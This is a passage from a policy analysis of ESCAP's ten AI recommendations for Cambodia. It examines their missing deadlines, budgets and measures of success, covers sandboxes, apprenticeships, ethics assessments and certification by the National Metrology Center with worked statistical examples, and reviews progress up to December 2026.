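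Cambodia lacks the resources to help every group at once. ESCAP writes in *Frontiers of Inclusive Innovation* that inclusion involves trade-offs, such as whether to invest in the centre or the periphery. The guidelines suggest that starting with women could be a good approach, because they are half the population. Cambodia's report does not rank its many proposals for inclusion.

The telecommunications ministry will have to make some of these choices in the national AI strategy. The OECD's June 2026 summary of the draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) lists six priorities, which cover skills, data and infrastructure, AI use in particular sectors, ethics, and research and collaboration. The summary does not mention inclusion, although the ministry could still set targets for women or rural districts under skills.

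## The ten recommendations and how to check them

ESCAP ends its report with ten recommendations. An auditor checking in 2030 whether Cambodia had followed them would need to know who was responsible for acting, the deadline, the budget and the measure of success. The table shows what the final chapter contains on each of these points.

| Recommendation | Main action | Body responsible | Deadline | Money | Measure of success |
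|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business productivity | Set up a National AI Task Force; run pilots and sandboxes | The task force, once it exists | None | State funding for pilots, no amount | None |
| 2. Infrastructure and data | Extend fast internet; build data centres and cloud services | None | 2–3 years for the data centre and cloud | Private partners and foreign funding, no amount | None |
| 3. Skills | Start paid apprenticeships; fund study abroad | Education ministry, for teaching reforms only | 2030, as a general vision | Funding for study abroad, no amount | None |
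| 4. Research | Share the cost of AI prototypes with firms | Finance and science ministries | None | State and firms, no amount | None |
| 5. Public services | Plan the use of AI in government; collect Khmer text | Digital Government Committee | 2030, as a general vision | "Dedicated funding", no amount | None |
| 6. Ethics | Adopt a national ethics framework | None | None | None | None |
| 7. AI literacy | Run a national campaign | None | None | None | None |
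| 8. International work | Write a plan for partnerships | None | 2030, as a general vision | Joint funding with partners, no amount | None |
| 9. Inclusion | Support cheap tools and design them with users | Khmer Enterprise or the National Incubation Center, as examples | None | None | None |
| 10. Open and verifiable AI | Test and certify AI systems | National measurement centre, by implication | None | None | None |

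Twenty-four of the 40 cells in the last four columns are empty. No recommendation includes an amount of money or a measure of success, and the ethics framework and the literacy campaign are blank in all four columns. The only definite timetable, two to three years for the data centre and cloud, has no start date.

A study can't commit a ministry's budget, which explains some of the gaps, but this one could still have offered estimates. The Cambodian government does set numerical targets. AKP's *RGC Launches Bold Strategy to Transform Cambodia's Startup Ecosystem* (2026) lists four from the start-up strategy that the finance minister launched in August. They are 300 start-ups joining incubation programmes, 100 start-ups receiving investment, 30 million dollars in total investment, and a better rating on an index of the start-up sector. These targets have faults, since a start-up counts towards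 the 300 even if it closes a month after joining, but an auditor could check whether they were met.

### The National AI Task Force

ESCAP wants a high-level task force of several ministries to drive the national AI strategy, secure political support and oversee the work. The task force would also choose pilot projects, supervise sandboxes and find money to collect Khmer text. In its recommendation on public services, ESCAP also calls for an "AI governance task force" and puts the Digital Government Committee in charge of coordination. It is unclear whether these are the same task force.

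A task force without a budget or the authority to settle disputes could do little that Cambodia's two existing councils can't already do. It would also need specific tasks.

Malaysia created a National AI Office within its digital ministry in December 2024 and gave it seven tasks for the first year, including producing a code of ethics and a five-year action plan. Whether the documents exist is a weak test, because an office can publish a plan that nobody follows, but any journalist could check it after twelve months.

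Cambodia may not need the task force. According to the OECD, the draft national strategy assigns coordination to the Digital Government Committee and an Inter-Ministerial Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. It also provides for annual action plans, performance indicators, regular reports and an evaluation by the end of 2030. This covers most of what ESCAP wanted. However, working groups often consist of officials rather than ministers, and officials may struggle to settle disputes about money.

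### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. A lender with a new credit model might get permission to make 500 loans to farmers over a year, on condition that a loan officer reviews every refusal. The regulator could stop the trial if the model rejected too many reliable borrowers. At the end, the regulator would approve the model, ask for changes or refuse it.

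Britain's financial regulator opened an early and widely copied sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms that entered it went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital than firms that did not. So the sandbox seems to have helped firms find investors. The study did not measure whether customers were safer, and some investors may have taken admission as the regulator's endorsement.

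A sandbox usually relaxes rules, but Cambodia has few AI rules to relax. It makes most sense in banking and medicine, where firms already need licences. Elsewhere, the benefit would be reassurance. If Cambodian investors really treat anything the law does not expressly allow as forbidden, a letter of permission could help a start-up a lot.

Regulators also need staff who understand what they oversee. ESCAP suggests sandboxes for start-ups, government pilots, university courses and crowdfunding with digital tokens, and no single Cambodian regulator is likely to know enough about all of them. The tokens are the riskiest idea. ESCAP hopes they would bring in small domestic investors, but China and South Korea banned initial coin offerings, a similar way of raising money, in 2017 after a wave of speculation and fraud. ESCAP accepts that the scheme would depend entirely on supportive regulation.

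### AI Singapore's experiments and apprentices

ESCAP's "lab-to-market" pipeline is meant to get research through the "valley of death", the stage between research and a commercial product where many projects fail. Its main component copies AI Singapore's 100 Experiments programme, in which a company brings a problem that no product on the market solves and engineers build a first working version of a solution. Under the programme's early terms, AI Singapore paid up to 250,000 Singapore dollars, the company contributed at least as much, and a project took 9 to 18 months.

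Requiring matching contributions keeps out companies that only want free software, but it would also exclude nearly all firms in Cambodia, since most are tiny. A cheaper version of the programme could work. If 20 projects cost 60,000 US dollars each and the state paid two thirds, it would spend 800,000 dollars, about two and a half times what the National Incubation Center had reportedly given to start-ups by the time of the report. The finance and science ministries could judge the programme by how many companies still used their prototype a year later.

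AI Singapore also runs the apprenticeships that ESCAP wants to copy. Apprentices receive a stipend, train for about two months and then spend the rest of a nine-month course on real projects, often from 100 Experiments, which gives companies extra engineers. ESCAP proposes linking apprenticeships to company projects in Cambodia too, with placements of six to nine months. That length would suit Cambodian graduates, since employers say they need about that much mentoring before they can define a problem themselves.

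Mentors are hard to find because Cambodia has few experienced engineers and loses some to jobs abroad. Singapore's government committed up to 150 million Singapore dollars to AI Singapore for its first five years, which paid for such engineers. Cambodian engineers overseas could perhaps supervise projects online. ESCAP also wants to send researchers to Singapore as visiting scholars, with incentives to return.

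AI Singapore has reported that around nine in ten of its apprentices found work in AI. Applicants have to pass a technical test, so many apprentices would probably have found such work without the course. Cambodia could learn more by also following applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 45 of 50 apprentices had AI jobs six months later, and so did 30 of the 50 applicants just below them, the course would have raised the share by about 30 percentage points.

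ESCAP's proposed research management system is less urgent. AI agents would read grant applications, look for overlaps and suggest partners, and ESCAP wants to make the system a flagship project for AI in government. But Cambodia spends so little on research that an official could probably find the overlaps by reading a list of the applications. ESCAP also recommends publishing clear rules on who gets time on the science ministry's computing platform, which would be more useful.

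### Ethics by design, impact assessments and liability

The national ethics framework would combine UNESCO's and ASEAN's principles with Buddhist values. It would also require "ethics by design", meaning that developers consider possible harm from the start of a project. For example, before collecting any data, a lender would identify who might be wrongly refused a loan and make sure the data included them. If it waited until the model was finished, it might have no records of rural people to correct the model with.

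ESCAP wants the framework to "mandate" this approach and "require" assessments, but also says the framework could be a code of conduct, which would be voluntary. The government could bind itself first by writing the requirements into its contracts for AI. ESCAP also recommends procurement rules that would let start-ups sell AI services to ministries, and those rules would be a good place for these requirements.

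One recommendation would require an ethical impact assessment before AI is used in policing, social benefits or critical infrastructure. Canada has had a similar requirement since 2020. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire before an automated system helps make decisions about people. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more outside review and human involvement. Departments must also publish the results.

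Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to verify. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools across the Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. Some of the tools did not need an assessment because they did not help make decisions about individuals. Still, Cambodia would do well to begin by publishing a list of the AI systems its ministries use, so that outsiders could notice when an assessment is missing.

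Liability rules may matter more than either measure to someone harmed by AI. ESCAP recommends such rules in its chapter on ethics, but they do not appear in the final chapter, so someone working only from the ten recommendations would not draft them.

Such rules are hard to agree on. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. A broader update of Europe's product liability law succeeded. It treats software as a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Cambodia could likewise extend its ordinary rules on defective products to software, so judges would not have to decide what counts as AI.

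### The literacy campaign

ESCAP recommends a national campaign to teach people how to write instructions for AI, check its answers and stay safe online. Students, teachers, civil servants and small business owners would each have their own lessons.

In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched a free online course, Elements of AI, to teach 1 per cent of Finns the basics. More than that signed up, and the course later attracted over a million people worldwide. But enrolment figures don't measure how much people learned, and a course that is mostly text suits a country where nearly everyone reads well and uses the internet. In Cambodia, spoken lessons over a messaging app might reach more people.

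Teachers could test whether the campaign worked by showing people ten chatbot answers, four of them false, before the course and again three months later. They would have to count the true answers people rejected as well as the false ones they caught, because otherwise somebody who distrusted every answer would get full marks.

### What a measurement centre can certify

The report's most unusual proposal is to involve the science ministry's National Metrology Center in testing AI. Metrology is the science of measurement, and ESCAP wants the centre to develop ways to measure data quality, the performance of AI models, and properties such as bias and safety. Independent testing would then support a "Trustworthy AI" certificate, which the government could make compulsory for high-risk systems in the public sector.

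An inspector checks a market scale by putting a known weight on it. A laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, which another laboratory has compared with a better one still, and so on back to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call this traceability. Each laboratory also states how far its measurement could be wrong. As a result, a trader in Phnom Penh can trust a scale made in Osaka.

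Fairness and the quality of an AI system's Khmer have no standard unit of measurement. Examiners have to choose the questions and decide which answers are right, so two competent laboratories could give the same system different scores. A certificate for an AI system therefore means little without a description of the test.

| What the centre could certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|
| A named version's score on a described test | The same score on other kinds of question |
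| Error rates for rural and urban people in a sample | That the system is fair in every sense |
| The loss of accuracy when X-rays are blurred by a set amount | That no other fault in an image will mislead it |
| The electricity used for 1,000 answers | That the answers are worth the electricity |
| The accuracy of a sensor that supplies the data | That people will make good decisions with the results |

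Fairness has several definitions, and they can conflict. If farmers and shopkeepers repay loans at different rates, a lender generally can't give reliable applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan and also have equal default rates among the farmers and shopkeepers it lends to. The centre could measure both, but somebody with political or legal authority has to decide which matters more.

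The centre's traditional skills apply most directly to measuring electricity. ESCAP wants publicly funded AI projects to disclose their energy and water use, and the centre could check those figures with calibrated meters long before it had staff who could measure bias.

### A Khmer chatbot that scores 75 per cent

Suppose a ministry builds a Khmer chatbot to answer questions about registering a business. The centre gives it 200 questions and it answers 150 correctly, a score of 75 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of those people ask, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

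1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

The chatbot would therefore probably answer between 69 and 81 per cent of all such questions correctly. The centre would need four times as many questions to halve the margin to 3 points.

The ministry then updates the chatbot, which now answers 158 of the same questions correctly, or 79 per cent. Suppose the update corrected 14 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong. The 4-point improvement has a margin of error of slightly more than 4 points, so it could be due to chance. A certificate that gave only the two scores would imply an improvement that may not be real.

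Scores for smaller groups are less certain because they rest on fewer questions. If 40 of the original 200 questions used everyday rural speech and the first version answered 24 of them correctly, it scored 60 per cent on those questions, give or take 15 points. It scored 79 per cent on the other 160. The gap is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 35 points. An examiner would need many more questions in rural speech to certify equal service for rural people.

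Rare dangerous answers are even harder to detect. Suppose none of the 200 answers was dangerous, for example by sending a user to a fraudulent payment page. A common rule of thumb estimates the upper limit of the true rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, so the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. With 10,000 questions a day, that would mean up to 150 dangerous answers.

These calculations apply only to questions like those in the test. The score of 75 per cent doesn't apply to questions about land titles, to spoken questions if the test was in writing, or to questions about a law that parliament passed the following month. ESCAP therefore overstates what certification can do when it calls it a "verifiable guarantee of quality and safety".

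Unlike a market scale, a chatbot can change substantially between inspections, because a supplier can replace a cloud model overnight. A certificate should name the version and lapse when the version changes. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the ministry can keep the same file and an inspector can confirm that nobody has altered it. An open model still needs testing, because a public model may be unchecked. Examiners can also test a closed model by asking it questions.

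ESCAP wants both openness and verification, but publishing all the test questions could make verification less reliable. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and scores would then rise without any improvement in the chatbot. The centre could publish its method and some example questions and keep the rest secret. It would also need protection from its own ministry, which runs a computing platform and wants Cambodian AI products to succeed.

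### AI measurement in 2025 and 2026

ESCAP acknowledges that tests of AI often lack standard measures. In 2025 a team led by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only about 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare results. A Cambodian certificate with a margin of error would therefore have been better than common practice.

Standards are also at an early stage. An international standard from 2025 covers the bodies that audit how organisations manage AI, but a well-managed company can still have a bad chatbot. European standards organisations missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that support the EU's AI law. In January 2026 the American standards institute, NIST, published draft advice on automated tests of language models.

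Governments have begun to test AI together. In 2025, several countries' AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, tested models in ten languages, including Malay but not Khmer. That December, their network changed its name to put measurement and evaluation first. By 2026 there were also Khmer tests that hadn't existed when ESCAP was writing, including Google's translated maths and reading questions and the 50 questions by a native speaker. The National Metrology Center could build on this work.

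The Cambodian centre could also get outside help. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has signalled that it might support the centre, and Cambodia belongs to the Asia Pacific Metrology Programme. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the centre had tested an AI system. AKP's *Cambodia, Laos Reaffirm Cooperation in STI and MSME Development* (2026) reports that Hem Vanndy, the science minister, discussed national quality infrastructure with the Lao ambassador in July. That term covers measurement and standards in general, mostly for ordinary goods. A sensible first project would be to test one government chatbot and publish the result with its margin of error.

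### What had happened by December 2026

Cambodian ministries worked on several of the ten subjects in 2026, but much of that work began before the report's launch. Chea Vannak's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) covers a list that the telecommunications ministry published in January, almost three months earlier. The list includes a national AI research centre for education, an assessment of AI ethics, a digital skills roadmap for 2024–2035, the draft AI strategy, a Khmer–English translation tool and a government AI platform. The ministry was celebrating a rise from 145th to 118th place in the index, so it had a reason to make the list long, but the list still shows that work on ethics, skills and public services was already under way.

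According to the OECD, the skills roadmap is meant to guide universities' courses, companies' recruitment and students' choice of subject. That overlaps with ESCAP's third recommendation. The plan for a national centre for AI and data science also predates ESCAP's recommendations. MPTC's *His Excellency HAK Sok Heng, Under Secretary of State, led a meeting* (2026) reports that in talks with France's development agency on 23–26 March, the two sides already had a feasibility study and were discussing a detailed action plan.

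After the launch, most of the visible activity was training. In June, AKP reported that the telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, had instructed all his ministry's leaders and officials to learn about AI and use it. His ministry and the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology helped the Club of Cambodian Journalists run a course on 28 July, according to CEN. In August, the Cambodian Red Cross taught AI basics to about 90 staff and volunteers, with technical help from the Royal University of Phnom Penh, AKP reported. The National Assembly's secretariat opened a course on 25 September, according to CEN.

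A national literacy campaign would include courses like these, but separate organisations ran them for their own staff or members, and nothing suggests that they were following ESCAP's plan. Chea Vandeth also told a UN official in July about scholarships, community technology centres and computer rooms in primary schools, according to AKP. These could also help with inclusion by reaching people whom a course for journalists would not.

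The telecommunications ministry led Cambodia's AI diplomacy in Geneva and Shanghai. The science ministry was active in the ASEAN science committee, which ESCAP names as a useful partner. AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to Regional STI Cooperation at 89th ASEAN COSTI Meeting* (2026) reports that Hul Seingheng, who had supervised the ESCAP report, led Cambodia's delegation to the committee's June meeting. Delegates discussed research, skills and a regional plan for 2026–2035, but the article does not mention AI.

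Dates alone can't show whether the report had any influence. The telecommunications ministry took part in COPAI, so ideas from the sessions could have reached its officials long before the launch. But the consultation draft of the *National AI Strategy* offers little evidence that they did. Its list of acronyms includes UNESCO and the science ministry, but neither ESCAP nor COPAI. This is only weak evidence against influence, since people often borrow ideas without naming the source. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Announcement on the Progress of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* records that the ministry also invited public comments on the draft. If published, those comments might show who asked for what.

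The report's influence will be easiest to judge from the proposals that nobody else in Cambodia seems to have been planning. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a paid national AI apprenticeship, a Cambodian version of 100 Experiments or a certificate for trustworthy AI. If the science ministry starts placing apprentices with companies for six to nine months, ESCAP could reasonably claim some of the credit.
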